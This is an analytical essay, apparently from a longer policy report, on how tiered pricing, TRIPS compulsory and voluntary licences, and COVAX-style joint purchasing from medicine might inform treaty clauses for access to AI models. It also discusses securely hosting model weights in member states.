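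The launch figures don't clearly show the policy's effect. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the data company GlobalData counted 35% fewer launches across Europe in the ten months after the announcement, but warned that regulatory delays and supply problems also played a part. Staples and colleagues found that the decline began around November 2024, six months before the order, and followed an earlier fall in American launches. In July 2026 they thought it was too early to attribute the decline to the policy. Some individual decisions are easier to interpret, such as Insmed's delay of its lung medicine Brinsupri in Europe, which BioSpace's *Pharma's Reluctance To Serve Europe To Dodge MFN Drug Pricing Is Chilling* cites as an example.

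Decades of reference pricing in Europe reduced access to medicines, made prices less transparent and pulled them towards those of high-income countries, according to a study described in ISPOR's *"Most-Favored Nation" Drug Pricing Strategy May Backfire* (2025).

This matters for AI because the United States is home to most of the leading developers. A government that objects to Germans paying less for medicines might also object to a treaty under which Germans, or Brazilians, paid less for American models. An access clause would at least need richer members to promise not to use the discounted price in their own negotiations. In 2002, Britain made such a promise about medicine prices in developing countries.

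### AI prices by country

AI companies already charge less in some countries, without a treaty. In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, in India for ₹399 (roughly $4.50) a month (Willison, 2026, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). From November 2025 OpenAI gave new Indian subscribers a year for free. Go cost $8 a month when it reached the United States in January 2026, and OpenAI said it adjusted the price in some markets (*Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026).

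The Indian discount is about 45%, but income per head in India is about a thirtieth of the American level. A year of Go costs about 2% of average annual income in India, at ₹399 a month, and about 0.1% in the United States, at $8 a month. The Indian price looks aimed at students and office workers in cities, much as Flynn and colleagues would predict.

Their objection has less force for AI than for medicine, because a developer can sell several versions of the same service. An Indian who can't afford ₹399 for Go can still use the free tier, whereas a half-strength HIV drug would be of little use to a poor patient. The weakness for an access clause is that the discounted version isn't the frontier model. At the January launch, Go offered ten times the free tier's message allowance, but only with GPT-5.2 Instant. The stronger GPT-5.2 Thinking came with the $20 plan and GPT-5.2 Pro with the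 $200 plan.

Developers who build on the models get no such adjustment. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no lower rates for poorer countries, so a start-up in Nairobi pays the same $40 per million output tokens as one in New York.

Large government deals have not followed income either. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer days later. Estonia, another high-income country, arranged ChatGPT for its secondary schools the same year. These deals make commercial sense because a government customer brings prestige, trains future users and may pay full price later. A poor country's ministry offers less of each, and a company with no obligation to do otherwise will probably give the best terms to the buyers it most wants.

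The Ramsey formula suggests that developers could sustain a real discount mostly at quiet hours, unless donors paid for the busy ones. Assume that a million output tokens cost $5 to produce on a chip that would otherwise be idle (a guess, since developers don't publish the figure). With k at 0.8 and e at 4, a price-sensitive country would pay $6.25. If the chips are full, the cost, c, is the $40 that the displaced customer would have paid, and no price below $40 covers it.

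### Who would set the tiers

In medicine, the companies have mostly decided which countries get lower prices. Some used the World Bank's income groups, some used the UN's list of least developed countries, and some gave all of sub-Saharan Africa their lowest price. Bristol-Myers Squibb put southern Africa, which had the world's highest HIV rates, in its second tier and charged $547 there for a drug that cost $412 in its lowest tier.

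An AI treaty could instead write the World Bank's income groups into its text. Any cutoff would create disputes over the countries just above it, because the groups don't account for inequality within countries. South Africa and Brazil, for example, count as upper-middle-income but are among the most unequal countries in the world.

The leaders of Gavi and the Global Fund once promoted an international framework for tiered pricing of medicines. Civil society groups objected because they feared it would leave governments less room to license generic competitors (Ooms, Forman and colleagues, 2014, *Could international compulsory licensing reconcile tiered pricing of pharmaceuticals*). Danzon and Towse disliked published schedules because a published discount can become the standard one, so that no company offers more, and because companies can refuse to take part if they accept some bad publicity.

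The schedule also needs a rule for calculating the price. The EU's rule of 75% off would reduce the $40 rate to $10. Its alternative, production cost plus 15%, would require an auditor to decide whether to count a chip as idle or full, and the answer could change by the hour. *Value-based tiered pricing for universal health coverage* proposes that each country pay according to the value a product provides locally. Health economists can estimate a vaccine's value from the illness it prevents. Estimating the value of a model would be much harder when one ministry uses it to summarise records and another uses it to write software.

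A negotiated price might be more practical. Danzon and Towse want a buyer that bargains for poor countries and commits to buying a set volume in return. The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues propose would resemble that buyer, but it could lose its bargaining power if its members could buy only from two or three developers whose data centres were already full.

### Whether location checks can stop resale

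Tokens are easier to resell than pills because nothing has to be shipped or repackaged. If the discounted price were $10 per million tokens and the list price $40, a reseller could undercut the developer by charging $30 and keep $20. Buyers wouldn't need to worry about counterfeits at customs, but they would have to trust the reseller with their data.

A developer can check which country a connection comes from, but users can disguise this with a virtual private network for a few dollars a month. The country that issued a payment card is harder to fake. Identity documents are harder still, but requiring them excludes people who have none and gives a foreign company a record of what each person asks. These checks would probably stop most casual users in Ohio from claiming an Indian subscription to save $3.50 a month. They would be less effective against organised resellers, who already supply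 the grey market that American security agencies described in September 2026. Some of the resellers' customers want the answers for distillation.

The developer can at least close an account as soon as it suspects resale, a power that GlaxoSmithKline lacked in 2002.

For developer access, what counts as resale is unclear. Suppose a company in Nairobi uses discounted tokens to run a customer-service product and sells it to shops in London. The American AI company might consider this resale of its discounted model in Britain, while the Kenyan government might consider it part of the local software industry that the discount was meant to create. If the clause allows such exports, British firms will open offices in Nairobi to get the lower price. If it forbids them, Kenyan firms can use the discount only to serve customers who have little money.

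A clause could avoid much of this by giving the discount to named institutions, each with a fixed quota. A teaching hospital that suddenly used ten times its normal volume would be easy to notice, and the quota would cap the loss. A similar restriction in medicine, reserving low prices for the public sector, misses many poor people. Moon and colleagues note that more than 70% of the tuberculosis drug market in India and the Philippines is private, and that poor rural patients often depend on private shops because public clinics are scarce.

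## Compulsory and voluntary licences

Thailand used a compulsory licence to override Abbott's patent on Kaletra in 2007. TRIPS gives every WTO member this power. Most use it rarely, because the rules are awkward for a country without drug factories and because a licence can anger a trading partner. Companies now often grant voluntary licences on terms they choose.

### The conditions in Article 31

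Article 31 of TRIPS contains no list of acceptable reasons for a compulsory licence. It sets conditions, and a government that meets them can license almost any patent:

1. The government considers each case separately, so it can't license every HIV drug in one order.
2. The company that wants to make the drug first asks the patent holder for permission on reasonable commercial terms. According to IPPT's *Article 31*, a government can waive this step in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use, such as treatment in public clinics.
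3. The licence covers a stated purpose and is not exclusive, so the patent holder can keep selling.
4. Production goes mainly to the home market. This is Article 31(f), which later caused most of the trouble.
5. The patent holder receives "adequate remuneration", which reflects the economic value of the licence. The WTO's text gives no percentage. For the HIV drug efavirenz, Thailand set a royalty of 0.5% and Brazil 1.5%.
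6. The patent holder can ask a court or another independent authority to review the licence and the payment.

In the late 1990s, governments and drug companies disagreed about how freely a country could use these rules. WTO members settled much of the argument in November 2001 with the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health. It confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for a licence and decide what counts as an emergency. A country can issue a licence without an emergency, but an emergency lets it skip the negotiation.

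### What the licences did to prices

Efavirenz is the clearest comparison because two countries licensed the Merck drug within six months of each other. Colombia's first compulsory licence, for ViiV's HIV drug dolutegravir, is more recent.

| Country and drug | Year of licence | Company's price per patient per year | Generic price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, efavirenz | 2006 | About $470 | About $225 |
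| Brazil, efavirenz | 2007 | About $580 | About $165 |
| Colombia, dolutegravir | 2024 | About $1,200 | Under $50 |

Before Brazil issued its licence, Merck offered a 30% discount, which would have cut the price to about $400. Brazil wanted the price Merck was by then offering Thailand, about $240. When Merck refused, Brazil bought generics from India. It also planned to make the drug itself, but its state laboratory took almost two years to deliver the first batch.

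Governments have often obtained lower prices just by threatening to issue a compulsory licence. In August 2001 Brazil announced that it would license Roche's HIV drug nelfinavir, and nine days later Roche agreed to cut the price by 40%. That October, after letters containing anthrax had killed several people, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and Bayer cut its price from $1.77 to $0.95 a tablet. These threats worked because another manufacturer could plausibly supply the drug. A country with no factory and no willing exporter has much less bargaining power.

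Countries can face commercial and political pressure over compulsory licences even when the licences are legal. Abbott responded to Thailand's licence by withdrawing its applications to sell seven new medicines there, including a version of Kaletra that didn't need refrigeration. The US Trade Representative then moved Thailand to its "priority watch list" of countries with weak intellectual property protection. In 2016 Colombia considered a licence for Novartis's leukaemia drug Glivec. Colombian diplomats in Washington warned in leaked letters that the plan could endanger American funding for the country's peace process. Colombia imposed a price cut but didn't issue the licence.

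Article 11.4 of the Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025) addresses this pressure by reaffirming that WTO members may use TRIPS and the Doha Declaration "to the full" and requiring parties to respect such use. This protects only use that is consistent with TRIPS, so a government that dislikes a licence can still argue that the licence violates TRIPS. The article has no legal force yet, because states can't sign the agreement until they adopt its unfinished annex.

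### Countries without factories

Article 31(f) made compulsory licences nearly useless to countries that had no drug industry. Rwanda could issue a compulsory licence, but no Rwandan company could make the pills. A Canadian company could make them, but under a Canadian compulsory licence it would have had to sell most of them in Canada.

The Doha Declaration recognised that countries with little or no capacity to make drugs could struggle to use compulsory licences. WTO members agreed on a temporary solution in 2003, which became Article 31bis of TRIPS in 2017. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it wants and how much, and, unless it is one of the least developed countries, shows that it can't make enough itself. If the drug is under patent there, the importing country also issues its own licence. The exporting country then issues a licence for that quantity only. The manufacturer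 must mark or package the product differently and publish details of each shipment online. The patent holder is entitled to payment only in the exporting country, based on the drug's value to the importing country.

Rwanda was the first country to use the system, buying a three-drug HIV pill from the Canadian company Apotex.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2004 | Canada passes a law allowing licences for export |
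| Mid-2006 | Canada's regulator approves Apotex's pill |
| July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO that it wants 260,000 packs |
| September 2007 | Canada grants the licence, about two weeks after Apotex applies |
| September 2008 | The first shipment leaves for Rwanda |
| September 2009 | The second and last shipment follows |

The order was for about 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat 21,000 people for a year. Apotex first quoted about 40 cents a tablet but eventually charged 19.5 cents, or $142 per patient per year.

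Defenders of the system point out that the licence itself took only two weeks. Apotex spent most of the time developing the pill, getting it approved, talking to patent holders and finding a country willing to order. But the system created some of these delays. Each licence covered one order for one country, so Apotex couldn't spread its costs over more orders, and it said it wouldn't go through the process again unless Canada simplified it. Few countries needed the system, since Indian companies could still make many older HIV drugs without a licence because India granted no patents on medicines themselves until 2005. No other country is known to have completed an import this way.

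During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bolivia tried to import a vaccine made under a compulsory licence. In 2021 it agreed to buy 15 million doses of a copy of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine from Biolyse, a small Canadian company. Canada never added COVID-19 vaccines to the list of products that could be exported under such a licence, and Biolyse delivered nothing.

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend several kinds of intellectual property protection for COVID-19 products. More than 100 countries supported the proposal, but a small group of rich countries did not. Correa and Syam explain that the decision members adopted on 17 June 2022 waived only Article 31(f). It allowed a developing country to make COVID-19 vaccines under a compulsory licence and export "any proportion" of them, in Syed's words. KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement*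 (2022) called this "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver".

The exception lasts five years and covers neither tests nor treatments. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to add them, a delay that Amnesty International (2022) criticised, but never reached agreement. The exception also came too late to matter much. The Serum Institute of India, the largest vaccine maker in the developing world, had stopped making its COVID-19 vaccine in December 2021 for lack of orders. By early 2024 no government had told the WTO that it was using the exception.

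### Licences that companies grant themselves

A voluntary licence avoids a dispute with the patent holder, but it lets the patent holder decide which countries benefit. The main intermediary is the Medicines Patent Pool, which the global health agency Unitaid founded in 2010. A company licenses its patents to the Pool, and the Pool grants sublicences to several generic makers. They must meet quality standards and may sell only in listed countries. These makers then compete for a market much larger than a single country's.

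Dolutegravir is the Pool's best-known success. ViiV licensed it in 2014, and generic companies combined it with two older drugs in one daily pill. That pill cost $75 a year in 2017 and less than $45 by 2023. Colombia was still paying about $1,200 for dolutegravir alone because it was outside the licence.

In October 2024 Gilead licensed lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all HIV infections, directly to six manufacturers in India, Pakistan and Egypt rather than through the Pool. The licences are royalty-free and cover 120 countries. The generic costs $40 a year. *Cheaper generic HIV prevention injection expected in December* (Musenze, 2026) gives the American list price as $28,218, about 700 times as much.

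The list of countries excludes Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, even though all four hosted one of the drug's main trials and have high rates of new infection, as i-Base points out. The Access to Medicine Foundation also names Colombia, Guatemala, Iraq and Lebanon as excluded. The contract restricts supply more than patents alone would. Brook Baker, a law professor who advises the campaign group Health GAP, told Positively Aware that the six manufacturers are not allowed to supply an excluded country even if Gilead has no patent there.

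In mid-2026, Brazil was still negotiating with Gilead over its twice-yearly HIV prevention injection. Jornal de Brasília's *Farmacêutica recusa oferta do Brasil por injeção semestral contra HIV* (2026) reported in July that Gilead had rejected the government's offer, in talks that also covered making the drug locally. Médecins Sans Frontières urged Brazil to issue a compulsory licence, as it had for efavirenz, according to allAfrica's *Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible* (2026). In September, Gilead and PAHO announced a way for Latin American countries to buy the drug together, but Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) objected that they had published no price, quantity or delivery date. In November, Brazilians could still get the injection only through studies, according to Prange de Oliveira's *HIV-Prophylaxe in Brasilien* (2026).

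The countries on the list also had to wait. The first generic shipment reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, nearly 26 months after Gilead granted the licences. According to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026), Uganda's first delivery was expected within days and Zimbabwe's in early 2027. XOL Africa's *Hetero begins African rollout of generic HIV prevention drug lenacapavir* (2026) reports that Hetero, another of the six manufacturers, planned to start with 300,000 vials for the same three countries. At two vials per injection, that would protect 75,000 people for a year.

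Until then, these countries depended on donors buying Gilead's own product. About 189,000 people in ten countries had received a first dose by November 2026. The Global Fund and the US government aim to reach three million by the end of 2028. Musenze found that several Ugandan clinics had no stock for second injections.

Cheap injections may also arrive without the tablets that people need to start using them. A new user takes four lenacapavir tablets over the first two days so that the drug reaches a protective level quickly. One licensed manufacturer told campaigners that it didn't plan to make the tablets, and another was months from applying for approval, according to Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026). Gilead replied that the licensees were now responsible for generic supply. Selling four tablets per person offers little profit, and none of the six licensees appears to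 be obliged to make them.

### The argument about incentives

Drug companies object that compulsory licences undermine research. If governments can end a patent holder's monopoly whenever a drug proves valuable, investors will put less money into medicines. They may first avoid diseases such as tuberculosis, because the countries most likely to issue licences make up most of the market for treatments.

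Supporters of licences reply that poor countries contribute little to the revenue that pays for research. In the example of Danzon and Towse's formula, the price-sensitive country paid $2.50 per unit towards research and the other country paid $40. This reply is weaker for Brazil or China, whose markets are large enough to influence investment.

The historical evidence mostly favours supporters of compulsory licensing. During the First World War, the United States confiscated German chemical patents and licensed them to American companies. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found in 2012 that American invention later rose by about 20% in the affected fields. In a later study, Moser and two other economists found that the German companies also patented more in fields where they had lost patents, perhaps because they faced new competition. But this seizure happened once, during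 a war, and a company that expects to lose its patent rights to every successful product might behave differently.

The industry's argument may be stronger for AI than for medicines. A drug company has years of patent protection in which to recover its costs, whereas a frontier model may lead for only a few months. A licence that took effect at release could cover most of the period when the developer can charge the highest prices.

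### Why vaccine makers needed know-how

Vaccines are harder to copy than pills because their quality depends on the manufacturing process, including details that companies keep secret. Regulators may also require new clinical trials for a copied vaccine, whereas a generic pill usually needs only a small study showing that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine showed how little permission to use patents could achieve on its own. In October 2020 the company promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it didn't teach other manufacturers how to make the vaccine. With WHO support, the South African company Afrigen tried to copy the vaccine using public information. By February 2022 Afrigen had made a laboratory-scale batch, but not a vaccine that clinics could use.

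AstraZeneca, by contrast, licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute in 2020 and also transferred the manufacturing process. The Serum Institute began supplying India's vaccination campaign in January 2021 and made more than a billion doses that year. The comparison is imperfect because AstraZeneca's vaccine used an older type of technology and the Serum Institute already had very large factories. Campaigners also argued that many companies could have made vaccines like Moderna's if someone had shown them how, an argument that likewise assumes they needed the know-how.

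Governments have been reluctant to force companies to share their technology. Article 11 of the Pandemic Agreement promotes technology transfer "as mutually agreed", which lets the company refuse. Article 12 lists licences for manufacturers in developing countries as one of several "options" for the contracts that companies would sign with the WHO.

### What a patent override would give an AI user

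A government that overrode every AI patent would gain very little. Google has held an American patent since 2019 on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and companies around the world use transformers without any known attempt by Google to stop them. Other companies lack the weights of the best closed models and enough chips to run them.

Article 39 of TRIPS requires members to protect valuable business information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The agreement has no provision for compulsory licences of such information like the one Article 31 makes for patents. The legal scholars Olga Gurgula and John Hull argued in 2021 that governments could nonetheless create compulsory licences for the secrets behind COVID-19 vaccines. If they are right, a country could pass a similar law for model weights, but it would still have to find someone within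 its jurisdiction who had a copy. Brazil, for example, could fine a developer's local sales office but couldn't obtain the weights there, because the office wouldn't have them.

A country might have a copy of a model's weights on its territory if the developer served local users from a local data centre. The threat of a compulsory licence would give the developer a reason to move the weights abroad. If it did, the country would lose faster service and local processing of its data.

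Regulators in a large market can sometimes force a foreign company to reveal its secrets. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information that their server software needed to work with Windows. Microsoft complied fully only in October 2007 and paid more than €1.6 billion in fines over the dispute. Few governments could apply that much pressure, and a frontier model would be long out of date after three and a half years.

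A compulsory licence for a chip, like one for a vaccine, doesn't provide the means to manufacture it. Article 37 of TRIPS allows governments to license a chip's layout without the owner's consent, on conditions taken from Article 31. For semiconductor technology, Article 31 restricts compulsory licences to public non-commercial use and remedies for anti-competitive behaviour. A health ministry might qualify, but it would still depend on the few companies that can manufacture advanced AI chips.

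The nearest AI equivalent to a patent override may be permission to distil, which means training a model on another model's answers. A government could refuse to enforce OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on distillation in its courts. Local companies could then train on the answers they had collected without fear of a lawsuit at home. The developer could still close their accounts, which would be worse than what Abbott did to Thailand, because Abbott withheld new medicines, whereas an AI developer could withdraw products the country was already using.

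None of the main AI access proposals calls for compulsory licensing of frontier weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative comes closest, with its interest in patent pools. The more developed proposals for compulsory licences favour AI companies. In December 2025, for example, an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on copyrighted works in return for royalties.

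### Running the weights in a member state

A voluntary licence could give a country more. A developer might allow a local operator to run its model in a secured data centre, for listed users and a fixed period. It would resemble the licence to a generic manufacturer, except that the operator would run the model without being able to read or copy the weights. The arrangement could work like this:

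1. The operator installs chips that keep the weights encrypted except while the processor is using them.
2. Before the model starts, the chips send the developer a signed report of the software they are running. Engineers call this remote attestation.
3. The developer checks the report and releases the decryption key.
4. Approved software filters requests and counts usage for the royalty.
5. The data centre restricts how much data can leave, so that nobody can quickly send out a copy of the weights.

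The last step takes surprisingly little bandwidth for a model that produces only text. If the building's outgoing connection carried one megabit per second, far less than an ordinary home connection, it could send about 31,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, or 2.7 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day. Sending a file the size of Kimi K3's weights, 2.8 terabytes, over the same connection would take 259 days, by which time the model would probably have lost its lead.

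The connection limit doesn't protect against someone attacking the chips inside the building. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with protected memory. They could also forge the reports that show an Nvidia chip is running in its protected mode. The attack requires physical access, which a host government could easily arrange. A developer would need its own guards or international inspectors, or enough trust in the host to accept the risk.

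The decryption key also determines how secure the country's access is. If the developer must renew it every month, it can cut the country off almost as easily as with hosted use. If the key never expires, the developer can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A treaty could give the key to an international body with rules for suspending access, but the developer's home government would have to accept this, and the United States seems unlikely to do so after the suspension of June 2026.

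Companies already sell something similar. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models on hardware in customers' own data centres, including installations with no internet connection. Singaporean government agencies were among the early customers. So a developer will sometimes place closed weights in a foreign government's data centre, at least when the customer is rich and the two governments are friendly.

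A poorer country would still have to pay for the building, the electricity and the chips. Competition among licensed operators could reduce their margins, but not the cost of the chips. The licence would also have to cover new models as they appeared, since a single named model could be out of date before the data centre opened. It would have to require the operator to install a stated amount of capacity, or it could fail in the same way as the lenacapavir licences, which allow six companies to make the starter tablets but don't ensure that any of them will.

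## COVAX and the joint purchase of vaccines

A government that cannot make a vaccine, even with a licence, has to buy one, and in a pandemic it bids against every other government. In April 2020 three organisations set up COVAX to replace this competition with a single buyers' pool. Gavi did the purchasing, the WHO handled policy and allocation, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that funds vaccine research, invested in vaccines still under development. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought and shipped the doses. The founders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2009, when rich countries reserved most of the pandemic influenza vaccine before factories produced it.

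### Rich and poor buyers in one pool

Richer members of COVAX made an upfront payment and promised to buy their allotted doses, and in return COVAX guaranteed them enough vaccine for 20% of their people, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID-19* (Eccleston-Turner and Upton, 2021). Another 92 countries, mostly low-income and lower-middle-income, paid nothing upfront. Governments and foundations donated the money for these countries' doses through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment.

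Rich countries had a reason to join COVAX because nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work. Suppose each candidate had a one-in-three chance of success, independently of the others. A country that ordered one candidate would have a 67% chance of ending up without a working vaccine, compared with less than 2% for a pool that ordered ten.

But a large rich country could order several vaccine candidates by itself, and COVAX allowed its members to do so. Britain had agreements with seven manufacturers for about 357 million doses, more than five for each resident. Eccleston-Turner and Upton found it hard to see what COVAX could add for such a country.

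These were advance purchase agreements. The buyer typically pays part of the price before regulators have approved the vaccine, and commits to taking the doses if they approve it. If they don't, the buyer may lose the prepayment. The buyer gets a place in the delivery order, and the manufacturer gets cash and a likely sale, which help it order ingredients, borrow money and expand its factories. Eccleston-Turner and Upton object that companies keep the profits from success while public buyers share the losses from failure, although they accept that the money speeded up production. AstraZeneca began making its vaccine in June 2020, months before any approval, with about $383 million from CEPI.

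Many of COVAX's early deals were less firm. By early 2021 it listed these:

| Supplier | Doses | COVAX's description of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 170 million | Advance purchase agreement |
| Serum Institute of India | 200 million, with options for up to 900 million more | Agreement |
| Johnson & Johnson | 500 million | Memorandum of understanding |
| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | 200 million | Statement of intent |

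Excluding the options, only 16% of these doses came under what COVAX called an advance purchase agreement. Eccleston-Turner and Upton expected manufacturers to serve buyers with firm agreements first, as they had in earlier pandemics.

COVAX's donor fund was modeled on a commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine, for which five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in 2009. Under such a commitment, donors pay a fixed subsidy for each dose that a poor country chooses to buy, until the money runs out. The country also makes a small payment, so that donors don't finance vaccines nobody wants. The $7 a dose that Gavi paid GlaxoSmithKline for about a fifth of its pneumococcal doses included the subsidy. The price without it was $3.50.

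COVAX changed the model by allowing its fund to pay the full cost of a dose and to order vaccines before approval. But it kept the assumption that a promise of future purchases would produce enough supply for poor countries. Reddy and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Failure of COVAX* that economists first proposed such commitments for diseases that companies neglected because the patients were few or poor. Companies needed no encouragement to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, since the whole world wanted one. Poor countries' main problem was that richer buyers wanted the same doses.

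### Deliveries from 2021 to 2023

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Gavi (2023) divides this target into 950 million for the donor-funded countries, up to 950 million for countries paying for themselves, and up to 100 million for people in humanitarian crises. The donor-funded doses would cover roughly 20% of those countries' populations, enough to protect health workers, older people and others at high risk. In September 2021 COVAX lowered its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses, but it delivered fewer than 1 billion.

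| Date | Doses delivered since the start | Countries and territories reached |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2021 | 38 million | 100 |
| End of 2021 | Almost 1 billion | 144 |
| End of 2022 | Nearly 1.9 billion | 146 |
| 2 October 2023 | 1.97 billion | 146 |

The figures for 2021 come from *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), the first independent evaluation that Gavi commissioned. The figures for 2022 come from Gavi, and those for October 2023 come from *COVAX Update* (Sim, 2023). COVAX closed on 31 December 2023, having supplied "nearly 2 billion" doses, according to UNICEF's *COVID-19 vaccinations shift to regular immunisation as COVAX draws to a close* (2023).

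COVAX came much closer to its target for poorer countries than to its overall target. Cooper and colleagues count 833 million doses for donor-funded countries in 2021, and Gavi says the total passed 950 million in mid-January 2022. Some critics use mismatched figures, as when Reddy and Acharya compare 823 million doses for donor-funded countries with the 2 billion planned for all countries. *'I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised'* (Nunes, Mckee and colleagues, 2025) puts COVAX's deliveries at about 1.2 billion doses, which is too low for a final total and may be an older count.

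The annual total also hides how late the doses came. Deliveries to poorer countries were small and irregular in the first half of 2021, rose slowly in the third quarter and jumped in the fourth. By then many rich countries had vaccinated most of their adults.

Gavi's estimate of lives saved comes from a model that COVAX commissioned from Imperial College London. The researchers estimated that vaccination prevented 6.5 million deaths in the donor-funded countries in 2021, and they attributed about 857,000 of these to COVAX. That is 13% of the prevented deaths, although COVAX supplied 24% of the doses, probably in part because so many of its doses arrived at the end of the year. By the end of 2022, the estimate for COVAX had risen to 2.7 million.

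This counts deaths prevented by the doses COVAX supplied. Without COVAX, some countries would have bought other vaccines or received donations directly, so the scheme itself probably prevented fewer deaths.

### The cost of signing late

The most precise explanation for the delays comes from two economists at the IMF and the World Bank. Agarwal and Reed (2022), in *Financing Vaccine Equity*, collected the dates on which governments signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers:

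| Income group | Contracts | Earliest signed | Average month signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 211 | May 2020 | December 2020 |
| Upper-middle | 135 | August 2020 | February 2021 |
| Lower-middle | 105 | August 2020 | March 2021 |
| Low | 8 | February 2021 | May 2021 |

They then ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, on 367 contracts that had led to at least one delivery. It estimated how the month of the first delivery depended on the month of signing, the country's income group and the vaccine. If the regression had left out the vaccine, a delay caused by a manufacturer's production problems would look like the result of signing late.

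On average, signing one month later delayed the first delivery by 0.43 months. Low-income countries signed five months after high-income ones, which delayed their first deliveries by 5 × 0.43 = 2.2 months. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries also waited 1.4 months longer than rich countries that had signed at the same time for the same vaccine. The total delay was 3.6 months, and late signing accounted for 60% of it.

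The 75% figure comes from a second calculation that treats 2020 and 2021 separately. Among contracts signed in 2020, the month of signing made no clear difference. In 2021, when the queues were longer, each month's delay in signing cost 0.82 months. Five months then cost 4.1 months out of a total delay of 5.6, or about 75%. (Counting the small negative estimate for 2020 as well would reduce this to 71%.)

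Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, gave a similar account. He said he had written to heads of state asking them to order, and that by the time poorer countries ordered, the company had already allocated the doses.

The result is useful but narrow. Agarwal and Reed measured when the first delivery arrived, which might be small, not when a country had enough vaccine. Only half of the eight low-income contracts had led to any delivery, so the finding for the poorest countries depends mostly on data from slightly richer ones. The data cover contracts that governments signed for themselves and exclude COVAX's purchases, which Agarwal and Reed call outliers.

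Signing earlier might also have achieved less than the regression suggests, because rich countries could have responded by offering more money. Agarwal and Reed accept this possibility but note that prices held steady or fell during 2021 even as orders accelerated. They think earlier orders could have encouraged companies to build more capacity, which would have left more vaccine for everyone.

### Late money, rival buyers and a single supplier

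COVAX started with little cash. In June 2020 its fund for poorer countries had $300 million. At the $4 a dose that UNICEF reported for AstraZeneca's vaccine, this would have bought 75 million doses, 8% of the 950 million the fund needed. It could have reserved more, because prepayments are smaller than the full price. The fund had $2 billion by December 2020 and about $10 billion by June 2021. Poorer countries couldn't easily borrow the difference, because the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank would not finance vaccines before regulators had authorised them.

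Cooper and colleagues disagree with Agarwal and Reed and are less sure that money explains the timing. They agree that COVAX initially lacked the cash for big commitments, but found it unclear whether this strongly affected when it signed deals, or whether signing dates largely determined delivery dates. Cooper and colleagues studied COVAX itself through documents and interviews, while Agarwal and Reed had better data on other buyers. Neither group could observe what COVAX would have received if it had started with $10 billion.

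Rich countries' own deals made the shortage worse. EU officials at first advised member states to stay out of COVAX because they expected "higher prices and later supplies". The EU joined in September 2020 but kept buying separately, and the European Commission secured at least 1.9 billion doses, about four for each resident. COVAX's designers had expected rich countries to make some purchases of their own, but not so many or so quickly.

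Reddy and Acharya compare this with the economist Amartya Sen's account of famine, in which people starve even when food is available, because others can pay more for it. More money for COVAX would have helped, but the obvious donors were the governments bidding against it, and they would have been funding a rival's purchase of doses that their own voters wanted.

Reddy and Acharya conclude that the failure was predictable. This is hard to dismiss as hindsight, because Eccleston-Turner and Upton warned in March 2021, before most of the delays, that COVAX would become one more competitor for doses and that poorer countries would wait.

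Dependence on one manufacturer explains much of COVAX's own delay. Most of its early doses for poorer countries were due from the Serum Institute, and India halted exports in April 2021. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), the second independent evaluation, identifies reliance on a single source as the main reason for short supply before 2022. COVAX made its first commitment to the Serum Institute in June 2020, about when rich countries began signing deals, so late signing cannot explain this part of the delay.

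The criticism of COVAX's governance is harder to connect to delivery dates. Nunes and colleagues reviewed 109 documents and interviewed 23 people. They found that donors, international agencies and the consultancy McKinsey helped to shape the fund for poorer countries, while the countries themselves had little influence. Campaign groups and poorer countries asked for a role in May 2020 and entered the governance structure only in October. An early plan to allocate vaccines by need gave way to separate terms for richer and poorer members, which some interviewees saw as the price of getting rich countries to join. (Only three of the 23 interviewees were based in a poorer country, all of them in Kenya, so the study has some of the same problem.)

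Cooper and colleagues report, for example, that this influence won rich members the right to choose among the vaccines on offer and to buy doses for a larger share of their people than donor-funded countries would get. A board with more members from Africa might have rejected these terms and concentrated on the countries that had no other supplier, but it would still have needed cash and a manufacturer willing to deliver.

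### What the poorest countries received

COVAX's defenders emphasise how much the poorest countries depended on it. In 2021 it supplied 79% of the doses that reached low-income countries according to Cooper and colleagues, and 82% according to Gavi. Over the whole pandemic it supplied 74%, and 52 of the 92 eligible countries got more than half of their doses from it. Twenty-three of the 92 had never received help from Gavi before and would have had to find vaccines on their own without COVAX. COVAX also generally paid the lowest prices on the market.

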